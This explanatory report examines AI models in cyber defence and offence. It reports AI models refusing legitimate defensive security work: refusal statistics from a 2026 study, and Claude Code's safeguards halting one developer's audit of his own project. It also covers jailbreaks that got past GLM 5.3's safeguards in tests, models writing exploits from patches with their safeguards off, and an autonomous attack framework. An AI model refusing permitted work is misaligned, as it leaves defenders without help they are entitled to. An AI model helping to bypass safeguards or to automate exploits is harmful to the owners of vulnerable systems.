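*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of refused defensive work, analysed 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the three models tested, all older ones from 2024, refused 12.2 per cent overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent, GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6 per cent.

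| Defensive task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

The models refused 30.5 per cent of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 per cent of the others. Saying that the work was authorised seemed to make refusal more likely. The models refused 21.8 per cent of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6 per cent of those that did not. When the researchers removed the mention of authorisation from the requests that had it, the refusal rate for those requests fell to 13.7 per cent. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate such statements with attackers, who often falsely claim to be authorised.

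The study measured the models' own refusals, so its results may not apply to Fable 5, which has separate classifiers. The totals may also be too high, because the program that detected refusals by looking for typical phrases counted vague answers and advice to consult a professional as refusals. Requests with alarming words may also have asked for riskier things. Judging by the overall rate, only about one request in 20 contained such words, so the finer comparisons rest on small numbers. Still, the tasks that most resemble attacks had the highest refusal rates, as one would expect if the models were judging requests by that resemblance.

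Evidence about Fable 5 itself is patchier. SC Media reported that Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group, wrote at the model's launch that it rejected anything remotely connected with security, even a request to read a blog post. The security researcher Matt Suiche found that asking it to write secure code triggered the safeguards.

A small anonymous test, seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, seems to contradict them. Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions, but all 43 were about biology, chemistry or medicine. It answered all 15 questions on computer security. With only 15 questions, the true rate of blocking harmless security questions could be as high as about one in five. More importantly, these were multiple-choice questions about facts, and defenders mostly want a model to work on code. A filter could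 easily allow a question about what an exploit is and still block a programmer's request to fix a flaw.

When safeguards block a request to Fable 5, an older model usually answers it, which is less of a setback for the user than a refusal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results from Agents' Last Exam, a set of tasks in many subjects. Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it handled itself. On tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6 per cent, close to the 15.8 per cent Opus 4.8 achieved when it took the whole test alone. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, but diverted users seem to lose most of the newer model's advantage.

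Anthropic has reduced how often its security safeguards interrupt users. On 1 September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could expect roughly 60 per cent fewer security-related interventions per session. The change was partly a response to developers' complaints, and one founder said his customers wanted to depend less on Claude because of the interventions. It isn't clear from this figure how many of the remaining interventions are mistakes, or whether more attackers now get through.

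The problem persists. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page that covers versions up to Fable 5.2, says the models can assist with routine security work but users "should expect high fallback rates". The page adds that Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model answers, but only in the subjects where its false-positive rates are lowest, and cybersecurity is not one of them. The classifiers also check files and search results that the model reads, so a defender can trigger a block with material somebody else wrote. This presumably happens often in incident response, where much of the material comes from an attacker.

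### An audit finished elsewhere

In November 2026, the developer techtipsy asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to look for easy security improvements in his own project. It found a simple oversight that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. His *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes how he finished with GLM 5.3, a Chinese *open-weight model*, which anybody can download and run without its developer's supervision. A company in the EU hosted the copy he used. The model confirmed that the flaw was real, helped fix it, and checked that the fix worked.

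He could have applied for an exemption, but he objected to waiting several days, showing an identity document and letting Anthropic keep his data, with no guarantee of approval. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, points out that Anthropic's rules expressly allow people to test systems they own. The developer had broken no rule, but nothing in his request could prove that the project was his. Although this is one person's experience, and he does not say which Claude model he was using, it shows in detail what a false positive can lead to. This developer knew of an alternative and cared enough to use it, but others may give up.

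Attackers can use the same alternative. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM 5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, but the developer's own account also suggests that GLM 5.3 does security work with few restrictions. Fasano and colleagues accept that the model can help defenders too.

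With the wide margin in the example, the filter blocks 99 attackers and about 5,000 defenders. If nine out of ten of those attackers switch to an open-weight model that serves them equally well, the filter stops only about ten, or one for every 500 defenders it blocks. Some defenders will switch too, so the filter will hinder fewer of them, but many work for organisations that would not let them send private code to an unfamiliar model. The filter is therefore most useful for skills that no unfiltered model yet has. Anthropic's attempt to block only the flaws that other models would miss follows this reasoning, but it requires the classifier to estimate how hard a flaw is to find. There are also fewer such flaws each time a stronger open-weight model is released.

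## What happens when defenders get the strongest model first?

A safety classifier judges a request only by its text, but a developer can also check who sent it. Under differential access, defenders who pass a check get the full model, and everyone else gets a weaker or more heavily filtered one. Developers hope that defenders will repair the most important software before attackers have a comparable model. Anthropic and OpenAI were both running such schemes by mid-2026.

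### Three degrees of restriction

*Asymmetry by Design*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, sorts the options for giving access to a model by how dangerous the model's skills are. For lower-risk skills, it recommends *Promote Access*, in which the developer opens the model to everyone and actively encourages important defenders to use it. For medium-risk skills, it recommends *Manage Access*, in which the developer controls who gets the model and gives some defenders priority. For the most dangerous skills, it recommends *Deny by Default*, in which only a select few get access, including some defenders so that the skills can still be used for protection.

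The choice also depends on the defender's role and on what IAPS calls its maturity, roughly its ability to use a powerful tool well and keep it safe. Often one of these favours giving a defender access and the other counts against it. A large bank's security team can guard its access to a model that writes exploits, but a town's water utility may have nobody who could, even though an attack on the utility might do more harm. A scheme that admits only mature defenders therefore tends to strengthen organisations that were already well protected. The utility still benefits somewhat if those defenders include the companies that make its software.

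### Who gets in

Project Glasswing began with much the same reasoning and strictly limited access to members Anthropic chose itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, named twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

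The announcement included examples of flaws the model had already found. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in the video library FFmpeg, was 16 years old and in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, from over 15 countries and many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were among those with access. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI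 are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to the model.

OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is closer to *Manage Access*. It offers specially tuned models to vetted companies and to independent security professionals, whom Glasswing left out. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, consider it less restrictive than Glasswing. OpenAI's related Daybreak proposal would build AI into defenders' routine work, such as reviewing code and planning for likely threats.

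People can also apply to join Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Until October 2026 the program had a single level, which relaxed the safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, now describes three tiers, all of which include recent Mythos models.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
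| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals must show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A firm that wants Red Team Access needs evidence such as a recognised testing accreditation or credit for a recently published flaw. A smaller firm without these can instead offer a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and proof of recent work. In-house red teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The US government helps review applications for the top tier, which the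 Glasswing members have now joined.

Checking applicants solves part of the problem that the classifiers couldn't, because producing an accreditation and a year-old company is much harder than typing that a test is authorised. But the check establishes only who the applicant is, not what each later request is for or whether a thief is using the account. Anthropic therefore keeps most members' data to look for misuse, requires them to replace their access keys at least every seven days, and bans extortion and physical damage in every tier. It also warns approved users to expect some mistaken blocks.

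Defenders may not need to use the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting people write their own requests. Since August, business customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code and return a list of flaws with suggested patches, which a person must approve. Customers can't prompt the model themselves, so they can't ask it for an exploit. This seems a good way to reach organisations that could not keep full access secure. It depends on customers scanning only their own code, since a list of flaws in somebody else's program is most of what an attacker wants.

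### What early access did for thirteen firms

In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London used public records to study what Glasswing changed. He collected about 177,000 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026, and followed 13 firms with early access: the 12 launch partners and IBM, which joined in May.

Other AI tools were improving too, so a before-and-after comparison of the 13 firms alone would mislead. Mosk therefore asked whether disclosures grew faster at those firms than at 267 Chinese firms over the six months before and after the launch. The Chinese firms could not have joined, because Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025. If disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups, the difference in growth measures the effect of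 access.

Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms more than doubled their disclosures, adding about 36 flaws per firm each month. The size of the increase depends a good deal on the comparison:

| Comparison | Increase in disclosures |
|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | about 120% |
| Chinese and Russian firms | about 120% |
| 27 best-known Chinese firms | about 90% |
| Chinese firms, with a separate allowance for Claude Opus 4.6 | about 60% |
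| 26 large firms from other countries, up to May | about 40% |

The Russian firms hardly matter, because they published only ten vulnerabilities in the whole period. The last two rows matter more. Chinese firms lacked every Anthropic model, including Opus 4.6, which went on general sale in February. When Mosk allowed for that separately, the effect of Mythos Preview fell by about half. This adjustment may be too large, since partners were already trying Mythos Preview in March. The 26 other firms, which include Oracle, Intel and Adobe, could buy the public American models. The comparison with them stops after two months, because some may have joined Glasswing in June, so it misses the Glasswing firms' biggest increases. "More than doubled" therefore fairly describes firms with Mythos Preview and other American models compared with firms that had neither, but the effect of Mythos Preview alone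 was probably smaller.

Chinese law could also skew the comparison with Chinese firms. It makes companies report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days and limits what they may share abroad. If the authorities had tightened these rules in April, Chinese disclosures would have fallen, and the Glasswing firms would have looked better by comparison without having improved. But Mosk found that Chinese firms published more of their own flaws after the launch, and that independent researchers were credited with finding more flaws in Chinese products. He also repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier and found no effect.

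In an outside count, *Disclosed CVEs*, Emberson (2026) found that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious vulnerabilities in June, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview.

Mosk found no sign that the firms had padded their totals with trivial flaws. Flaws rated above the median for the damage they allow rose by about 150 per cent, and flaws that anyone can exploit over a network without an account roughly doubled. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as the missing permission check in the invoice shop, rose about as much as memory errors, which a crash can confirm. Much of the increase came from the firms' own staff, whose credited finds rose from about four to 32 per firm each month.

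Repairs did not slow down, at least among the flaws that reached the public record. Mosk checked this with reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors and records when they ship a fix. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent. The groups that package Linux for users, none of which had access to the model, still took a median of one day to pass on a patch. But a flaw enters these records only once somebody has fixed and disclosed it. Glasswing partners had reported finding over 10,000 serious flaws within a month or so, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month, so most of the flaws the model found had not yet been both fixed and disclosed.

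Large vendors pay outside researchers for each valid flaw they report, so these researchers stood to lose when the vendors began finding more flaws themselves. Mosk followed 7,237 of them. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in that code than one who had never worked on it. The same researcher reported about two and a half times as many flaws as the other in the code of other firms outside China. Researchers were as likely as before to be active in any given month.

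If that is right, firms without access to the model also benefited, because skilled researchers moved to working on their code. The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because most researchers report very few flaws. For those who had worked mainly on Glasswing code, the drop amounts to about one flaw per researcher every two years. Some of that drop may also continue a decline that began in 2025.

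### Did attackers lose anything?

The most striking result is a drop in attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. The drop could be read as evidence that giving defenders the model first prevented most attacks.

The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can also fall just because firms publish more flaws. Suppose firms publish 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14. With a better model, the firms publish 3,000, and attackers again exploit 14. The share has dropped by two thirds, from 1.4 to 0.47 per cent, but nobody has prevented an attack. A threefold rise in published flaws is realistic. One of Mosk's methods, which gives more weight to firms with many flaws, such as Microsoft and Google, yields an increase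 of about that size.

The number of exploited flaws is therefore the better test, and it did not detectably change. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Mosk compared these firms with the 26 large firms outside China, because monitors take much longer to notice attacks on Chinese products. He attributes the lower share to dilution and calls the decline suggestive rather than established.

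His evidence on zero-days has the same problem. The share of flaws that attackers were already exploiting on the day of publication fell by about 70 per cent relative to Chinese firms and 60 per cent relative to the other large firms. But many zero-days come to light only because somebody notices an attack, whereas a model that reads code finds flaws whether or not anyone is exploiting them. Adding thousands of flaws found by a model lowers the zero-day share almost automatically, even if defenders are no better at finding flaws before attackers do. If they were better, the number of zero-days should fall as well, and it has not.

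It may be too early to see such a fall. The Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month, and before the launch attackers had probably already prepared most of the ones they used between April and September. Mosk's counts can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall, so early access might already have prevented some attacks without the counts showing it.

The study does support the more modest conclusion that the extra disclosures brought no matching wave of attacks within three months. This was far from certain, because every disclosure also informs attackers. A widely used scoring system rated the new flaws about as likely to be attacked as the old ones, and public exploit code for the Glasswing firms' flaws grew by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Attacks did not rise to match. Mosk thinks this is to be expected if attackers have limited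 capacity and pick only the most profitable targets. Chauvin also says attackers lack time, but expects AI to remove that limit, in which case attacks may still increase.

Some of the uncertainty comes from what nobody can observe. The records show when an attack became publicly known, not when it began, and the Glasswing firms' own security teams detect some of the attacks. Mosk can see that a vendor released a patch but not who installed it. His results are therefore about software makers, and we can infer little from them about the security of the hospitals and offices that run the software.

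### From finding flaws to fixing them

Within weeks, Anthropic noticed that the limit on progress had shifted from finding flaws to how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May. It had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported about 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked it to slow down.

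According to the update, the figure of 75 should be read with caution because many of the reports were recent and Anthropic probably missed some patches released without a public notice. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complains that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details others would need to check its numbers.

According to Anthropic, Mozilla, which has paid developers and an established way of sending updates to users, fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 after testing the same model, Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Companies using Anthropic's scanning product, which then ran on the weaker Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this was faster than the open-source work largely because the companies were fixing their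 own code. A volunteer who gets a stranger's report has to understand it, assess it and find time outside a day job to fix the flaw.

Mozilla's developers concluded that the flaws in a program are finite and that AI may find them all. That is plausible for old code that rarely changes. A browser gets new features all the time, so its developers would also need to have the model check each change before release, as many Glasswing partners now do.

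The open-source backlog has grown since May. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that, as of 2 November, outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of the model's candidates and confirmed 94 per cent of them, leaving more than 31,000 unchecked. VulnCheck points out that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings after September but recorded only 15 more fixes, for a total of 217.

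Comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 findings makes the programme look worse than it is, because most findings were unreviewed guesses that no maintainer had yet received. The public ledger may also be out of date. By the end of November, Anthropic counted 629 confirmed patches, still only about one for every eight flaws it had disclosed.

Maintainers also reject some of the reports they receive. According to VulnCheck, curl's developers decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. This is hard to reconcile with a confirmation rate of 94 per cent, unless reviewers and maintainers were judging different things. A reviewer may confirm that a bug exists, while a maintainer also asks whether it endangers anyone. Anthropic's figures from May are consistent with this explanation. Of the candidates that the model had rated serious and reviewers had checked, 91 per cent were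 real but only 62 per cent were serious.

The private part of the programme is probably much larger. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, more than the number of vulnerabilities published worldwide in the first ten months of the year. Many were presumably in companies' internal systems, whose flaws rarely appear in public records, so outsiders can't tell how many have been fixed.

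### How long does the lead last?

In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. But Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt write that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to it on cybersecurity benchmarks within weeks. The size of the gap depends on the benchmark. Mosk cites an American government test of exploit writing on which Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7.

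Open-weight models matter more for the length of the lead than a rival company's models do, because the company can vet its users, while nobody controls who runs an open-weight model. On the same test GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, scored 21.4. Mosk also cites AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 performed as well on cyber tasks as American models from four to seven months earlier. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Chinese models lag by three to seven months. By November, GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own. It may still be weaker than Mythos Preview, but the vetted defenders seem to have had that ability to themselves for little more than half a year.

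Stronger models keep appearing, and each one renews the defenders' lead. If open-weight models stay about six months behind, vetted defenders could find flaws about six months before anyone using an open-weight model can. The lead is useful to the extent that repairs take less than six months. For Firefox, which updates itself on most computers, six months is ample. Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, but that excludes the time the flaw waits for a reviewer and the time users take to install the patch. A hospital that can't interrupt its systems may need more than six months.

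The lead can also end early if somebody steals the model or gets into a member's account. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn that restricting a powerful model to a few organisations makes each of them a valuable target. During the dispute over Fable 5, the White House reportedly suspected that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Adding members broadens the defence but also gives attackers more possible routes to the model.

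Defenders never had much of a lead on simple flaws. Greg Otto, a CyberScoop reporter who describes himself as better with words than code, set out in October to find a vulnerability. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how two free AI models helped him choose a target, test it and report a real flaw in six hours. The flaw was in WPIDE, an add-on for the website software WordPress with more than 40,000 active installations, and it could let an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making changes the administrator never asked for. A security company confirmed the flaw within a day.

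This is one success, and people who tried and found nothing are less likely to write about it. Otto doubts that the flaw will cause a major incident, but restricting Mythos Preview did not stop anyone from doing what he did. Differential access protects best against attacks that need a very strong model, such as those on browsers and operating systems. The makers of that software are also the defenders who got the model first. The maintainer of a small WordPress add-on probably had no early access.

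### Defenders without access

Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic changed its disclosure policy for Glasswing in May, amid complaints from smaller organisations that limits on sharing the findings could put them at a disadvantage. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, had written to the company that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks. Sharing findings helps people who can act on them, but it also spreads knowledge of unpatched flaws, so Anthropic had reason to be careful.

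Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt think both companies' schemes focus too much on access. Critical infrastructure operators seemed less involved than technology firms, and many lack the staff to turn a model into working defences. Finding flaws faster may hurt these operators if they can't install the patches. They need help deciding which flaws matter most and what else to do when they can't patch, such as blocking outside connections to a vulnerable machine. Glasswing doesn't cover software that the US government writes for itself, which only the government can repair.

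Other defenders cannot afford to run the strongest model. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models. They want the government to negotiate access for public agencies and infrastructure operators, including to cheaper models that are good enough for routine work. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security, announced in August, pays in credits for Anthropic's own models. The credits help with scanning and writing patches but do not pay maintainers to read the results.

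The October tiers have removed some of these barriers. An independent researcher with a paid subscription can now apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. The developer who finished his audit with GLM 5.3 might still not apply, since he objected to showing an identity document and letting Anthropic keep his data.

Chinese and Russian companies still cannot get access, no matter what they can prove. Mosk writes that, relative to these companies, the firms with access roughly doubled the number of hidden flaws they removed from their software. He compares the restriction to an export control, except that a private company imposed it. The case for the restriction is obvious. Chinese companies must report flaws to their government, which also runs hacking operations, and a model that finds flaws in Chinese products will also find them in American ones.

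But the excluded firms also sell abroad. The Chinese companies with the most vulnerabilities in Mosk's data include the router makers Tenda, TOTOLINK and TP-Link, whose products are in homes and offices around the world. Attackers take over such devices in large numbers and use them together. A flaw that Tenda fails to find can therefore help them attack a company that had Mythos Preview from the first day.

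## Does publishing a fix help attackers?

When a software maker ships a patch, anyone with the old and new versions can compare them to see roughly where the flaw was, and often what kind of mistake it was. If the invoice shop had bought its software from a supplier, the supplier's patch would contain a new line that checks whether the visitor owns the invoice. Anyone who read that line would know that older versions lack the check. The patch would protect the shops that installed it but make the others easier to attack than they were before its release.

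The harm from publishing a fix depends on who already knew about the flaw. Criminals who are already exploiting it learn nothing from the patch, although other criminals may. If only the finder knew, the patch makes the flaw public, and people who update late are worse off than if nobody had fixed it. They are worse off only until someone else finds the same flaw, which Anthropic no longer expects to take long.

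How much a published fix helps attackers also depends on how quickly they can turn it into an exploit. Suppose that 100,000 machines run a program, and that 5 per cent of them get the patch on the first day and 90 per cent within a month. Attackers who need a month to write an exploit from the patch can attack 10,000 machines, while those who need a day can attack 95,000.

### From weeks of expert work to hours

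In 2008 David Brumley and colleagues showed that software could turn a patch into an exploit without a human analyst. *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* describes how they did this with Microsoft's patches for five of its programs. The method did not work on every patch, but they warned that sending out an update in stages lets early recipients attack users who are still waiting for it.

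For *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras searched records from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. Attacks before disclosure lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. An increase that large is possible only when the starting number is tiny. The study also looked at disclosure in general, and a patch is only one part of disclosure.

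Defenders usually still had some weeks to install a patch before attackers exploited the flaw it fixed. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, note that the WannaCry ransomware struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released its patch. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 N-days.

The researchers, who work at Anthropic, tested how much language models shorten that time. They gave models 18 patches for the part of Firefox that runs websites' code and 21 for the kernel, or core, of Windows. Firefox's source code is public. For Windows, the models had only the compiled program, which is much harder to read, and Microsoft's short public notices. Each model had three attempts per flaw, with its safeguards turned off and no internet access.

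| Test | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: proof of concept | 11 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| Firefox: working exploit | 2 | 8 |
| Windows: proof of concept | 15 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Windows: full control of the machine | 0 | 8 |

The older Claude Opus 4.5 managed only two of the Firefox proofs of concept. Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in model use, or about $2,000 each.

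These are best-case times, because the researchers counted only each model's fastest attempt. The exploits would also need more work before anyone could use them in a real attack. The Firefox test ran one component outside the browser, and the Windows flaws help only an intruder who can already run programs on the machine. Xiao and colleagues write that a lone operator can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon, which goes somewhat beyond their results, since 13 of the 21 Windows patches yielded no full exploit. Still, a step that used to take an expert weeks now often takes hours.

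The results also cast doubt on a common way of deciding what to patch first. Microsoft publishes a forecast of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, and the company had rated 14 of the 21 flaws "less likely" or "unlikely". Mythos Preview wrote proofs of concept for 13 of those 14, and took full control of the machine through one rated "unlikely".

### A framework on an exposed server

Attackers have begun to automate the same work. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) described a framework called exploit_agent, found on an exposed server. According to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026), its operator had connected it to several language models. The framework continually compared versions of popular web applications as patches came out, drafted an exploit when it identified a likely flaw, and ran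 the exploit with no human involved. Two months earlier, Google Threat Intelligence Group had said it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems like this against real targets.

The server also held data taken from victims, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The stolen data shows that the operator had broken into somebody's systems, but not how. The server also contained tools for guessing passwords, so some of the data may have come from simpler attacks.

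Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use models to study patched flaws than to search for zero-days, because a patch limits how much material they have to examine. A model searching for a zero-day may have to read a whole program and still find nothing.

Attacks on PaperCut's print-management software show how fast exploitation can spread after disclosure. In late August, attackers were already exploiting two flaws in the software together as zero-days. Within a day of disclosure, security researchers had used language models to write working exploits. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably relied on models to build its exploits hit hundreds of organisations, and in one case the intruders had administrator control of the network within minutes. Keeping the flaws secret would not have protected the first victims, but many later ones might have escaped if they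 had been able to patch within three days.

CISA's bulletin *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (1 December 2026) describes numerous incidents involving AI attack frameworks at US federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. According to CISA, these frameworks target the same vulnerabilities as before, but let attackers work faster and against more organisations.

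### What the time-to-exploit figures measure

Google tracks the average time from a patch's release to the first attack on the flaw it fixes. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, this fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* concludes that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists.

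That is alarming, but it is weak evidence on whether patches help attackers. The average time to exploit can fall below zero only if it includes attacks that came before the patch, and those attackers cannot have learned from it. A rising share of zero-days would pull the average down even if nobody got faster at reading patches. The share did rise for a time. Breaker Rolfe (2024) reports that zero-days made up 70 per cent of exploited flaws in 2023, up from 62 per cent in the previous two years. The average time to exploit fell from 32 days to five.

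VulnCheck's median of 80 days for the first half of 2026 doesn't necessarily contradict Google's figure, because VulnCheck counts from the day a flaw is published and a median doesn't show the extremes. Of the 884 flaws that VulnCheck knew attackers had exploited in 2025, nearly a third were attacked on or before the day of publication, according to an article on longform.social. Many others must have gone months without a known attack.

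CrowdStrike's finding that 88 per cent of attacks began within 48 hours of a public proof of concept applies to few flaws. The security company Tenable looked at almost 64,000 flaws from January 2024 to September 2025 and found that only 2.6 per cent had a public proof of concept. Attackers and researchers may also be drawn to the same flaws, so publication may not be the only reason the attacks followed so quickly.

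All these measures leave out the roughly 99 per cent of flaws that nobody is known to have attacked. Rapid7, another security company, counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws under confirmed attack in 2025, up from 71 the year before. That is still few compared with the tens of thousands of patches that could have guided an attacker. Mosk likewise found no wave of attacks to match the Glasswing firms' extra disclosures. The headline averages mix zero-days with flaws that nobody had exploited before the patch. To learn how much patches help attackers, researchers would need to measure the time from patch to first attack for the second group alone.

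### Forty-three days, or never

In the 2026 edition of Verizon's yearly study of security breaches, organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch flaws that CISA lists as already under attack, up from 32 the year before. These are the flaws they have the most reason to fix, yet CyberScoop reports that the more than 13,000 organisations studied had fully fixed only 26 per cent of them, down from 38 per cent. The 43-day median therefore presumably covers only completed fixes.

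Security Point Break (2026) reports that the organisations fixed about 30 per cent more flaws than the year before, counting each flaw on each machine separately. But the total number of flaws, counted the same way, rose from 296 million to 527 million. As CPO Magazine points out, the data end in October 2025, so they predate this year's surge in flaws found by AI.

Some of the delay comes from defenders' own tools. Tenable found that a flaw takes 15 days on average to appear in the National Vulnerability Database, the American catalogue that many scanners rely on. An organisation that waits for its scanner may not learn for two weeks that it needs a patch.

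Even well-run updates take time. Microsoft's Autopatch service, which manages updates for organisations, typically takes seven days to send a patch to 90 per cent of enrolled machines, and forces a restart on day 11. Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows exploits before any of those machines received the update.

Some machines never get the patch. Chauvin notes that household devices and infrastructure equipment rarely receive updates, and that some older devices cannot accept them. Other machines depend on software that its developers have abandoned. Routers are especially vulnerable because they typically lack software to detect an intruder, as Google Cloud points out. A patch to a shared component does not protect devices that never receive it, and it gives attackers a guide to exploiting them. Publishing the patch may still be right because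 it protects everyone who can install it, but it puts some people at greater risk through no choice of their own.

### Secrecy or openness

A maker cannot distribute a patch without also distributing the changed program. It can choose how much else to publish, and when.

The best argument for secrecy is that published details about a flaw save attackers work, and most people can install the update without them. Firefox, for example, downloads updates in the background, so its users don't need to know how the old version fails. Mozilla therefore restricts access to its detailed reports on flaws.

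The Firefox experiment suggests that withholding details now gains defenders little time. The models saw neither Mozilla's public notice nor its restricted report, and the researchers had removed the maintainer's test from the patch. Mythos Preview still produced 13 of its 14 proofs of concept within 40 minutes. However, the researchers gave the models only security fixes. An attacker watching Firefox's public code would first have to pick those fixes out from ordinary changes, and the experiment did not test whether models can do this. If models are bad at it, a software maker could still gain time by not revealing which changes concern security, though Madhavapeddy's argument about public clues suggests that the advantage would not last.

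The best argument for openness is that attackers can work out the details anyway, so secrecy mainly hurts defenders. A hospital that cannot install every patch at once needs to know which flaws are dangerous, which of its machines have them, and what it could switch off in the meantime. After Heartbleed, users unable to upgrade could disable heartbeats because OpenSSL had explained the problem. Outsiders also need the details to check whether a fix is complete, and official fixes sometimes leave gaps for years.

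The case for publishing a flaw's severity, the versions affected and any temporary protection seems stronger now that models can read patches. The case for publishing a working exploit is weaker, because the exploit saves even an attacker with a good model several hours and some money. Most defenders can act without it, except those who want to test a patch. Project Zero waits 30 days after a fix before publishing its report, which is a reasonable compromise for a browser but works much less well for an organisation that takes 43 days to install the patch.

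### Closing the gap

Mozilla has responded by releasing small Firefox updates roughly every week instead of every month. The patches in the experiment were in the public code, where anyone could read them, for a median of 19 days before users could install them the normal way. Mozilla could also keep fixes private until release day, but fewer people could then review them.

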